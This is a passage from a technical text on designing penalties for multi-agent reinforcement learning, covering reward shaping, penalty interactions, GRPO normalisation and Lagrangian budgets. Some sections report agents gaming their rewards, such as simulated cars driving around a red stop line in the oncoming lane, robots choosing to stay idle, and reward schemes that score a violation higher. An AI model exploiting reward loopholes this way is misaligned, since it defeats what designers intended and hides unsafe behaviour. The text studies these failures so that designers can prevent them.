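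The performance measure can't distinguish these possibilities. It records when the last agent finishes, so a team with one stuck agent scores the same as a team that never leaves the entry. The number of tasks completed per agent would show the difference. Training with r5 from a network that had already learned the task would also help, because it would show whether the agents keep working under the full penalties.

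### What the potential function does to the reward

Ritz and colleagues present their rewards as a form of potential-based shaping. They define a potential Φ, a running score that rises by 1 for each finished task and falls by 0.1 for each step and by the penalty weight for each violation. The reward at each step is the change in Φ.

Potential-based reward shaping (PBRS) normally adds such changes to an existing task reward, and the theorem described earlier then guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The paper states that its method "differs from PBRS in one detail", which is that the rewards use a discount factor of 1 while the learning algorithms mostly use 0.95. A more important difference is that the paper proposes to "omit primary rewards", so the potential differences are the entire reward.

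In the experiments without the emergency signal, this makes little practical difference. The running score changes by +1 when an agent finishes a task, −0.1 for every step, and minus the penalty weight for each violation. This change is just the usual task reward minus penalties, which can be used even though the shaping theorem does not cover it.

In the emergency experiment, by contrast, Ritz and colleagues set the learning algorithm's discount factor to 1 and moved the agents to a final state with zero potential at the end of each episode. They did so "to not break with the theoretical guarantees of PBRS".

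Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the guarantee needs this final state. For an episode of N steps, he derives

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Unlike the starting potential, the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on what the agent does. In his example, an agent can end the episode at either of two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second goal is better, but for any discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped reward makes the first more attractive. Setting the final potential to zero removes the problem.

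In the factory, the original return is zero because there are no primary rewards. The starting potential is also zero, since at that point no agent has finished a task, taken a step or broken a rule. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the sum becomes

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_N)] = −Φ(s₀) = 0

where s_N is now the last state before the move to the final one. Every episode has a return of zero, whatever the agents do. The table works this out for one agent in three different episodes.

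| Episode | Rewards before the end | Reward for the final move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks in 30 steps, no violations | 4 − 3 = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Standing still for 50 steps | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Four tasks in 25 steps, ignoring the signal for five of them | 4 − 2.5 − 5 = −3.5 | +3.5 | 0 |

The final move cancels everything the agent has gained or lost. Grześ writes that a zero final potential "neutralises" what the agent accumulated earlier. Ordinary shaping is meant to do this, because the task reward remains, but here the cancellation leaves no reward.

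The guarantee therefore holds only trivially, because it preserves the best policies of the original problem, and in a problem with no reward every policy is equally good. Bahrpeyma notes that with several agents the relevant guarantee concerns equilibria instead of a single best policy. That guarantee is also trivial here. Every agent's return is always zero, so no agent can gain by changing its behaviour, and every combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

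Restoring a separate task reward would not fix this, because shaping terms don't change which policy is best, even if that policy ignores the emergency signal. The penalties can change the best policy only if the final potential stays in the return. The reward is then an ordinary fixed penalty, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Yet the agents trained with rx in the emergency experiment did learn to finish their tasks and keep violations low. The code may not have passed the full final reward to the learning algorithm, or the agents may have been unable to link the refund to their earlier behaviour. Suppose two agents reach the end in the same position with all tasks done, but one ignored the signal for five steps. Its refund is larger by 5. If the agents' observations don't include a count of past violations, the network receives the same input in both cases and learns an average of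 the two refunds. Each violation still brings an immediate penalty, but the refund appears to arrive regardless, so the agents would learn as if the penalties were permanent.

If either explanation is right, the earlier comparison of incentives reasonably approximates what the agents experienced. The zero-potential ending can't by itself explain why r5 failed and rx succeeded, because both had it.

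The paper also uses this experiment to argue that the mismatch between discount factors of 1 and 0.95 has a negligible effect in practice. The evidence for this is weak because the emergency experiment differs from the others in the number of agents, the signal and the way episodes end, as well as in the discount factor. Only a second run of the same experiment with a discount factor of 0.95 could isolate the effect.

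### How far the results apply

All the evidence comes from one simulated factory. Ritz and colleagues tried several layouts and report results for the hardest. They hand-picked the penalty weights and the times at which rx added them, and they write that both probably matter a great deal. VDN's poor result with rx supports this, and another schedule might have suited VDN better.

Ten training runs per condition were a reasonable number for the time, but the reported means don't show whether one team ignored the emergency signal often or every team ignored it occasionally.

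The agents were also cooperative, with a common goal and one set of rules. Ritz and colleagues expect the problem to become much harder when agents' goals partly conflict, because each agent then needs its own reward derived from the shared specification. One example would be a factory where robots from several companies share the floor.

They end by suggesting to designers that a requirement the reward function doesn't need might not belong in the specification either. The path rule shows why this is risky. The agents had little reason to leave the paths because the simulator held them in place when they tried. On a real factory floor, a robot that leaves the path may find a shortcut or hit a machine, so the rule would matter even if training in the simulator never required a penalty for it.

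## How several penalties act on each other

The factory results did not show which of the four penalties slowed the larger teams. This is difficult to find out because penalties can interact, meaning their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Measuring an interaction

To measure the interaction of penalties A and B, a designer trains agents under four reward schemes: neither penalty, A alone, B alone and both. For any measure Y, such as collisions per episode, the interaction is

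interaction = Y(both) − Y(A alone) − Y(B alone) + Y(neither)

The table gives invented per-shift results for a team of warehouse robots, with one penalty for entering the walkway and another for collisions.

| Penalties in training | Steps on the walkway | Collisions | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Walkway only | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Collision only | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 6 |
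| Interaction | 0 | −3 | −4 |

Each penalty alone reduces deliveries by one parcel. With both penalties, the team delivers only 6 parcels, compared with the 10 it would deliver if the effects added up.

The walkway penalty alone increases collisions from 6 to 10 because all the robots crowd into the detour, so the collision penalty has more to prevent. It removes eight collisions with the walkway penalty and five without it, which gives the interaction of −3. However, it removes about four fifths of the collisions in both cases, so there is almost no interaction in proportional terms. A study should therefore report all four results so that readers can make either comparison.

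An interaction also takes more training runs to measure than a single effect. If results vary equally under all four schemes, the estimated interaction has twice the variance of a comparison between two schemes, so the designer needs twice as many runs per scheme for the same precision.

Testing four penalties singly and then all together can't identify which pairs interact. Four penalties form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four, so there are eleven possible interactions. The combined run shows only their total, in which a loss from one pair can cancel a gain from another. Measuring every pair takes eleven schemes (no penalty, four singles and six pairs), and measuring all eleven interactions takes sixteen. Training with all four penalties and then leaving out one at a time requires fewer schemes. This shows what each penalty contributes in the presence of the others, but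 not which of the others it interacts with.

### How interactions arise

Sometimes a penalty for breaking one rule also reduces violations of another. Suppose a car has a collision in 10% of its drives. A speeding penalty alone cuts this to 3%, a collision penalty alone cuts it to 2%, and both together cut it to 1%. The separate reductions add up to 15 percentage points, more than the original 10. The combined reduction is only 9 points because the two penalties mostly prevent the same collisions, so the interaction is +6 points.

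When two penalties do overlap, one usually teaches only part of the behavior the other targets. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars with a collision penalty but no penalty for ignoring stop signs. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for a vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty had taught the cars to give way in most cases where it mattered, but not who has priority. In 63 staged encounters there were no collisions, yet the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time.

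Avoiding one violation can also cause another. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. If the car drives on, it has a 50% chance of hitting the pedestrian, which carries a penalty of 10. If it brakes hard, it has a 30% chance of being hit from behind, which carries a penalty of 4. Approaching the crossing slowly avoids both collisions but loses 0.5 in task reward.

With only the pedestrian penalty, the best policy is to brake hard. With only the other penalty, the best policy is to drive on. With both, the best policy is to approach slowly, which has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1.2 for braking hard and 5 for driving on.

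Sisask and colleagues found that some simulated cars avoided a red-light penalty by breaking a different rule. The simulator penalises a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so some cars drove round it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest occurred because the training simulator and the test defined a violation differently. The reward also penalised facing the wrong way in a lane, but at the weights used in the test, this penalty was at most 0.025 per tenth of a second. A car would have to face the wrong way for at least four seconds to lose as much as the red-light penalty of 1. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

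Penalties that cause no trouble alone can add up until doing nothing is best. Suppose a delivery earns 1, and each of four penalties takes away 0.3 on average even if the robot drives as carefully as it can. With three penalties the robot still gains 0.1 per delivery, but with all four it loses 0.2 and does better to stay parked. The robot makes just as many deliveries under any two or three of the penalties, so a designer who tested only those combinations would miss the problem.

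Finally, a frequent small penalty can outweigh a rare large one. Suppose hard braking incurs a penalty of 0.05 per step and an emergency stop takes 20 steps, for a total of 1. Gentle braking avoids this penalty but has a 5% chance of a collision. With a collision penalty of 10, the expected penalty for gentle braking is only 0.5, so the best policy is to brake gently even though this sometimes causes collisions.

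The rare penalty is also harder to learn from. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a crash with a penalty of 10, and the total of the small penalties per episode has a standard deviation of 2. Halving the crash rate raises the average return by only 0.005, while chance variation in the small penalties typically moves the average of a 1,000-episode batch by about 0.06. A larger crash penalty helps only up to a point, because a batch contains one crash on average and the actual number varies mostly by chance.

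Some reward schemes apply a penalty by multiplying the reward, which changes the effect of the other penalties. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained language models that could look up safety rules before answering. A safe answer to a harmful request earned 1.5, and each faulty look-up subtracted 0.4. If an answer quoted made-up rules without a look-up, its whole reward was multiplied by zero, so its other faults made no difference. Multiplying by zero can also reward a violation when the score is negative. For example, an unsafe answer with one faulty look-up scores −0.4. Formatting errors also multiply the reward, and if they multiply it by zero, adding a formatting error would raise the score to 0.

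### Ranking violations by weight

A designer may want the agent to accept any number of lesser violations to avoid a single more serious one. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) ranks violations this way with a single penalty multiplier, C. The penalty at each rank is C times the penalty at the rank below.

| Event | Penalty | With C = 20 | With C = 50 |
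|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step through a bad region | 0.1 × C | 2 | 5 |
| Step through a worst region, or a bad end to the episode | 0.1 × C² | 40 | 250 |
| Worst end to the episode | 0.1 × C³ | 800 | 12,500 |

C has to be larger than the number of steps in the longest detour the agent might need. With C = 20, an agent that takes a 19-step detour through bad regions loses 38, which is less than the 40 it would lose for one step through a worst region. If the detour took 25 steps, the agent would lose 50, so it would do better to step through the worst region.

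The weights grow quickly because the lesser violation can happen at every step, so each new rank multiplies the penalty by C. With C = 20 and a penalty of 0.1 for an ordinary step, the penalty six ranks higher is 6.4 million. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, adding 0.1 to 6.4 million doesn't change the number, and a neural network's value estimates would stop reflecting the small penalties at much lower weights. If each penalty applies at most once per episode, weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are enough, since each is larger than all the smaller ones combined.

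The proofs also assume that each action always has the same result in a given situation. Suppose instead that one route has a 1% chance of a grave violation and the other is certain to cause 19 lesser ones. For the second route to be better, the grave penalty has to be more than 19 ÷ 0.01 = 1,900 times the lesser one. Rare accidents raised the threshold for a single penalty for the same reason.

Leahy and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalties made it harder for policies to converge, partly because early exploration produced very negative rewards. They added the penalties only once the agents could reach their goals, and they note that a smaller multiplier than the theory requires often works. Their demonstrations use the best policies from four training runs, so they show that the ranking can work but not how reliably it does.

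### Driving with varied weights

The largest experiments with several penalties and many learning agents come from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained road users in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world contains up to 150 agents, from pedestrians to trucks, all controlled by one neural network. The agents learn by interacting with copies of themselves, which is a form of self-play. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km and took under ten days on eight graphics processors.

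At the start of each episode, each agent gets its own random weights. The network's input includes the weights of the agent it is controlling but not those of the other agents. The table lists the main terms.

| Event | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | reward of 1 |
| Collision | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
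| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh driving | 0 to 0.1 per step for each comfort limit exceeded |

Some of the resulting agents drive cautiously, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. A user can change a trained agent's driving style by setting its weights, without retraining.

Within these ranges, how an agent should trade comfort against safety can vary widely. Suppose a car exceeds the braking limit for five steps to avoid a crash at 10 metres per second. With a comfort weight of 0.05 and a collision weight of 3, it loses 0.25 by braking and 4 by crashing, so braking is worthwhile if the crash is more than about 6% likely. With a comfort weight of 0.1 and a collision weight of 0, it loses 0.5 by braking and 1 by crashing, so the threshold rises to 50%. This calculation includes only the two penalties and leaves out any effect on later rewards.

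Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also changed the simulation to reduce conflicts between reward terms. They limited red lights to ten seconds because discounting discourages waiting. At their discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3 seconds, a ten-second wait lowers the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by 18%. If the later rewards are large enough, running a long red light is worth the penalty. They also switched off the small time penalty while a car stood still, so that it would not discourage waiting.

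To keep frequent, ordinary events from outweighing rare ones, they discarded the steps whose outcome was close to the critic's prediction, about 80% of the data. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without this filter did worse on a driving benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of their goals.

In the final test, 50 agents drove together with penalty weights of 3 for collisions, 3 for leaving the road, 1 for red lights and 0.05 for comfort. They averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). The test had no random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, and every driver was cautious. It shows that agents can learn to drive under several penalties without resorting to standing still, but not how the penalties interact, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not retrain the agents with individual penalties removed.

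A test of 200 random settings, in scenes based on recorded traffic, was used to find which weights change a trained agent's route most. The top six included the preferred position in the lane and the comfort weight, but not the weights for collisions, leaving the road or red lights. This may be because the car rarely comes close to a serious violation in ordinary traffic. Some of the terms clearly worked against each other. With a low comfort weight, for example, the car turned more sharply to stay in its lane and keep the reward for driving in the centre.

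Sisask and colleagues used a similar design with 32 agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and drew the three main penalty weights from 0 to 1. Cars with a low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. Collisions depended on both cars. Pairs in which both had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions, and 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a weight that low.

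These figures give a rough estimate of how drivers interact. The weights were uniform, so about 18% of pairs contained one careless driver and 81% contained none. If the 49% includes the 8%, pairs with no careless driver collided at 0.63 times the average rate, pairs with one at 2.3 times and pairs with two at 8 times. Adding the separate effects of two careless drivers would predict only about 3.9 times the average rate. Each careless driver multiplies the rate by about 3.5, so there is hardly any interaction in proportional terms, but the number of collisions that one car's penalty prevents depends on the penalties of the cars around it.

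Designers could also use random weights to test two different penalties together with little extra effort. They could group the agents by whether each of the two weights was high or low and compare the four groups. The comparison would be approximate, because the agents share a network and meet each other on the road. Neither driving study reports such a comparison.

### When the algorithm changes the mix

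The learning algorithm can change the balance between penalties even if the designer leaves the weights alone. One example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method mentioned earlier that compares a language model's attempts at the same task. It turns each attempt's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Developers commonly add up the task reward and the penalties before this step. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that each term then has an effective weight that differs from the one the designer chose:

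effective weight = chosen weight × standard deviation of the term ÷ standard deviation of the total

Terms that vary a lot between attempts can therefore dominate training, as *Decomposer* (2026) also points out.

Suppose the standard deviations within a group are 1 for the task reward and 0.5 for each of penalties A and B, and all three vary independently. With every weight set to 1, the effective weights are 0.82 for the task and 0.41 for each penalty. If the designer raises A's weight to 4, its effective weight only about doubles, to 0.87, while the task's falls to 0.44 and B's to 0.22. In groups where every attempt follows rule A, the task and B keep their full influence, so the higher weight reduces what the model learns about the task only where attempts differ in how well they follow rule A.

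*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a different problem, which occurs when reward terms offset each other. Suppose every attempt that solves the task also breaks a rule, earning 1 and losing 1, while the other attempts do neither. All the totals are zero. If a tiny length penalty then makes them differ by 0.001, dividing by the standard deviation makes this difference count as much as a large one would, and the model learns only to write shorter answers.

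Adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two attempts, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. If one attempt earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises again over the whole batch. Before that last step, the advantages in the example are ±0.71 if the better attempt earns one reward and ±1.41 if it earns both.

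They compared the two methods on using software tools, where answers had to follow a set format, and on mathematics, where answers had to stay within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives the results for tool use and for AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model and task | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Rule broken, GRPO | Rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
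| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better on both measures in every row, although GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few of the other mathematics tests. Following the length rule still lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy on AIME, which was 63.7% before training. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not fix GRPO, as the model then never produced the correct format in the tool-use task.

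Changing the weights had little effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. The length rule was much easier to learn than the mathematics, so the model satisfied it first even at a reduced weight. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, the 7B model's accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. That may be a good trade for length, but a safety rule would need the opposite condition, with task reward only for compliant attempts. If the safety reward were given only for task success, an attempt that failed the task would gain nothing by complying.

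Separate normalisation also makes rare violations count for more. If only one attempt in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its violation is 3.9 standard deviations from the average, compared with 1 if half the attempts break it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) treats this as an advantage for safety penalties, which might otherwise have too little influence. But the method amplifies violations of trivial rules and false alarms from the detector just as much. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that the minimum noise in its updates grows as the variance of the reward shrinks.

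Dividing each penalty by its own standard deviation makes penalties of 1 and 1,000 look identical, so a designer who wants to rank violations by severity has to apply the weights afterwards, as GDPO does. Even then, a weight ratio of 20 no longer means that one grave violation counts as much as 20 lesser ones, because the size of each term depends on how many attempts in the group broke that rule.

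## Fixed, scheduled and self-adjusting penalty weights

After choosing a set of penalties, a designer has to decide whether their weights should change during training. A fixed weight is the simplest option. It works with any learning algorithm, and the penalty for a violation is known before training starts. A scheduled weight follows a timetable, usually starting at zero and rising once the agents can do the task, which gives them room to explore. With a self-adjusting weight, the designer sets a limit on violations, and training raises or lowers the weight until the agents meet it. The designer therefore doesn't have to search for the right weight.

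### Adding penalties late

As with the untrained car that stayed parked, a penalty that applies from the start can make doing nothing the best behaviour within reach. Teams have an extra difficulty, because a move that will later be safe may depend on a partner that has not yet learned its part. Suppose two robots have to enter a loading bay together to lift a crate. Each earns 1 if both enter, and a robot that enters alone breaks a rule and loses 0.3. Early in training, each robot enters at random in 10% of its opportunities. For either robot, entering is then worth an average of

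0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.17

and staying out is worth 0. Both robots learn to enter less often, which makes entering even less attractive to the other. Without the penalty, entering is worth 0.1, so both learn to do it more. Once each enters 90% of the time, the designer can add the penalty, and entering is still worth 0.87.

The final weight and the best joint behaviour under it are the same either way. But this game has two stable outcomes, both robots entering or both staying out, and the schedule influences which one the team reaches.

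The designer can switch a penalty on at a set episode, raise it gradually, or wait to apply it until the agents complete, say, 80% of their tasks. The last option is safer when nobody knows how fast the agents will learn. Even a gradual rise can change the best route suddenly. If the weight of the walkway penalty rises evenly from 0 to 0.2 over 1,000 episodes, the shortcut remains the best route until the weight passes 0.14, around episode 700.

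Delaying a penalty allows more violations during training. If the robots enter the bay alone twice per episode and the penalty starts at episode 2,000, they will have broken the rule about 4,000 times by then. This is harmless in a simulator but hard to justify on real machines. The factory experiment was simulated, and its scheme rx left several rules without penalties for the first 2,000 of its 5,000 episodes.

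The agents also have to unlearn what they practised, because their value estimates still reflect the old reward. By then they may explore too little to find a compliant alternative. For algorithms that reuse stored experience, such as DQN, the designer should also store violations separately from the task reward, so that the algorithm can apply the new weight to old experience.

### A budget in place of a weight

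To use self-adjusting weights, the designer states a constrained problem:

maximise the expected task return, subject to expected violations ≤ d

Here d is the violation budget, for instance two collisions per shift. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average number of violations, C, with the budget. It then updates the penalty weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda):

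λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes. Between updates, the agents train on the task reward minus λ times their violations, as they would with a fixed weight. The table shows three updates for a warehouse team with a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.1.

| Round | Multiplier in use | Collisions per shift | Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
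| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.1 × (8 − 2) = +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.1 × (5 − 2) = +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1 | 0.8 |

In the third round the team has fewer collisions than the budget allows, so the weight falls and the team can go after more parcels. When there are several requirements, each has its own budget and multiplier.

The people responsible for the warehouse understand the units of a budget, and the budget can stay the same when the task reward changes. If the company had used a multiplier when it retrained its robot with a higher reward for urgent parcels, the weight would have risen until the robot met its budget again. However, the multiplier stops adapting when training stops.

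MAPPO-Lagrangian applies this method to teams. It keeps MAPPO's critic for the task reward and adds a second critic that estimates future violations. When it updates an agent's policy, it subtracts λ times the expected increase in violations from the expected gain in task reward. The multiplier λ can apply to the whole team's violations or to each agent's own, which raises the question of how to divide the team's violations among its agents.

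### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late. Suppose the warehouse team could meet its budget with a multiplier of 0.8 but needs five rounds to learn how to avoid collisions. During those rounds it has 8 collisions per shift, so the multiplier rises by 0.6 per round and reaches 3.0. The team then stops colliding, perhaps by hardly moving. This puts it 2 collisions under budget, which lowers the multiplier by only 0.2 per round, so the multiplier takes eleven rounds to return to 0.8. If the team is slow to speed up again, the multiplier falls too far, collisions return and the cycle repeats.

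A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but leaves the team over budget for longer. Violations can exceed the budget by any amount but can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise sharply in one round but can fall by at most ηd. It therefore falls slowly when the budget is small and never falls when the budget is zero.

A common remedy comes from control engineering, where a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller keeps a quantity such as temperature near a target. Applied to violations, it sets

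λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase in violations)

The designer chooses the three K constants. With only the middle term, the rule is essentially the ordinary update. The first term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The third raises the weight while violations are still growing.

With K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0, five rounds at 8 collisions bring the multiplier to 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.2. When collisions drop to zero, the next value is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 28 = 2.4. The ordinary update would have lowered it only from 3.0 to 2.8. The controller lowers an excessive weight faster, but in this example it also raises the weight higher, and the designer has more constants to tune.

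### How multipliers perform in practice

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a fixed weight, the ordinary update and a controller on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Four were navigation tasks and four rewarded simulated bodies for moving fast within a speed limit. They set two budgets per task and trained ten agents with each method, using PPO throughout. To choose the fixed weights, they tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on every task, with ten runs each.

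| Method | Average violations over budget | Highest return within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 7 of 16 settings | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 | 7 |
| Controller | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, none of the three methods met the budget. The ordinary update never exceeded a budget by more than about 11%. The controller's worst result was a violation cost of 27.5 against a budget of 10.

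These results favour self-adjusting weights over fixed ones, particularly since each task's fixed weights took 250 training runs to choose. The results are weaker evidence against controllers, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of constants. They set K_D to zero and the controller's other coefficients to 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the ordinary update. These settings, rather than the form of the update, could explain the difference in results.

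The average cost can also be within budget when individual runs are not. On one speed task with a budget of 400, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across runs, so some of those agents must have been well over budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need, which would leave a margin for this variation but reduce task reward somewhat.

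They also plotted the return agents achieved at each level of violations. The curve's slope is the extra return from allowing one more violation and, in theory, the value at which the multiplier settles. In one navigation task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and flatter above it, so tightening the budget would reduce return much more below 20 than above it. The best update method also changed with the budget within the same task, so comparing methods at a single budget can be misleading.

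### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They first argue that sometimes no weight leads to the solution the designer wants.

In their example, a learner chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). Its task loss, which it tries to minimize, is cos x, and its violation is sin x. As x grows, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the violation rises from 0 to 1. If the violation budget is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6 (about 0.52), where the violation is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

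With a fixed weight w, the learner instead minimises

cos x + w sin x

The penalised loss equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. Between these ends, it is always higher than at the lower end. A weight below 1 therefore leads to x = π/2, with twice the allowed violation, and a weight above 1 leads to x = 0, with no violation but the largest possible unpenalised loss. The theoretically correct multiplier for this budget is 0.58. Used as a fixed weight, it gives the desired solution the highest penalised loss in the range, 1.15, compared with 0.58 at x = π/2.

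Their second argument is that searching for a suitable weight takes extra training runs. They trained a small image classifier that was allowed to keep at most 50% of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They narrowed the range over five more runs and stopped at a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% active, within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven full training runs, while an earlier study had solved the same problem in one run using a multiplier.

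The example is weaker evidence about performance, because accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. A designer who only needed compliance could have kept the second network. Another experiment by Ramirez and colleagues shows a clearer loss of accuracy. A classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target, and the closest gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

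The third argument is that budgets make a company more accountable. Anyone who reads the specification can see when a company raises its budget from zero unsafe answers to five per thousand. Lowering a penalty weight from 10 to 8 may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. An auditor can also test whether a model stays within its budget, but a penalty weight implies no particular level of violations to test against.

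### What can be said for fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to firm requirements. They accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no natural threshold. If a warehouse operator wants less floor wear but has no maximum in mind, a penalty per metre driven expresses this preference better than an arbitrary limit.

They also concede that fixed penalties are easier to use. In their tests, multipliers added only 2% to 5% to run time, but the updates can oscillate or diverge. In their own cosine example, the ordinary update failed, and they needed a heavily damped controller to reach the right answer. Their experiments also don't involve reinforcement learning. In that setting, Spoor and colleagues found that multipliers often miss their budgets too. With either method, agents that comply in training may still break the rule in new situations.

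A designer who trains with a fixed weight can partly solve the accountability problem by publishing a limit, such as no more than one violation in 1,000 test episodes, and rejecting any system that exceeds it. Training would not aim at this limit directly, but compliance would be just as easy to check as if it did.

The case for multipliers is weakest when any violation is unacceptable. In the cosine example, x = 0 is the right answer when the budget is zero, and every fixed weight above 1 gives that answer. Ramirez and colleagues exempt methods that penalise only the excess over a limit. With a budget of zero, any violation is over the limit, so an ordinary violation penalty is exempt too.

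A multiplier, however, may never settle. For the corner-cutting robot described earlier, a budget of 0.25% leads to a multiplier of 10, but no finite weight eliminates violations. With a budget of zero, the multiplier therefore keeps growing as long as violations occur. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the constraint is impossible to satisfy. With a zero budget, this sign is ambiguous because occasional accidents during exploration also raise the multiplier.

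A designer whose violation budget is zero can choose a large fixed weight, estimate one with a method such as the Minmax penalty, or train with a small positive budget and then test that the agents commit no violations. None of these methods guarantees that a violation will never happen, so if the requirement must hold without exception, the agents also need a shield or another mechanism that blocks actions that would violate it.

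### When the right multiplier exists: one agent

Theory can settle whether suitable multipliers exist, which is a separate matter from whether training finds them. For any λ, consider the highest value that any policy can reach of

task return − λ × (violations − d)

This value is never below the best compliant return, because a policy within its budget loses nothing from the second term. The designer wants the λ that minimizes it. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best compliant return. If the gap is zero, the problem has strong duality. Otherwise, even with the best λ, the value is higher than what a compliant policy can earn.

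*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy uses less than the full budget. A budget of zero fails the second condition because a violation count can't be negative.

The proof relies on the agent's ability to choose at random. By mixing two policies, the agent can reach any combination of average return and average violations on the line between theirs. The learner in the cosine example cannot do this, because it must choose a single x. If it could choose x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability, its average violation and average loss would both be 0.5, compared with a loss of 0.87 for the best single choice.

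The theorem does not guarantee that an agent trained at exactly the right penalty weight will stay within its limit. Suppose the warehouse robot may cross the walkway in at most 10% of episodes. Its best policy is to take the shortcut at random one time in ten. At a weight of about 0.14, the shortcut and the detour are worth the same, so this mixture is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including crossing every time. In training, the multiplier tends to hover around 0.14 while the robot switches between routes, so its average crossing rate over many rounds can meet the limit even if the final policy does not.

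Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the approximation is good. Suppose rewards never exceed 1, the multipliers add up to 5, the discount factor is 0.99 and the network can match any policy to within 0.001. The loss is then at most (1 + 5) × 0.001 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.6, while returns can reach 100. They caution that most networks in use are less flexible than this bound assumes. Many output one average action and a spread around it, so they can't represent a policy of passing on either the left or the right but never through the middle.

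### Why teams are harder

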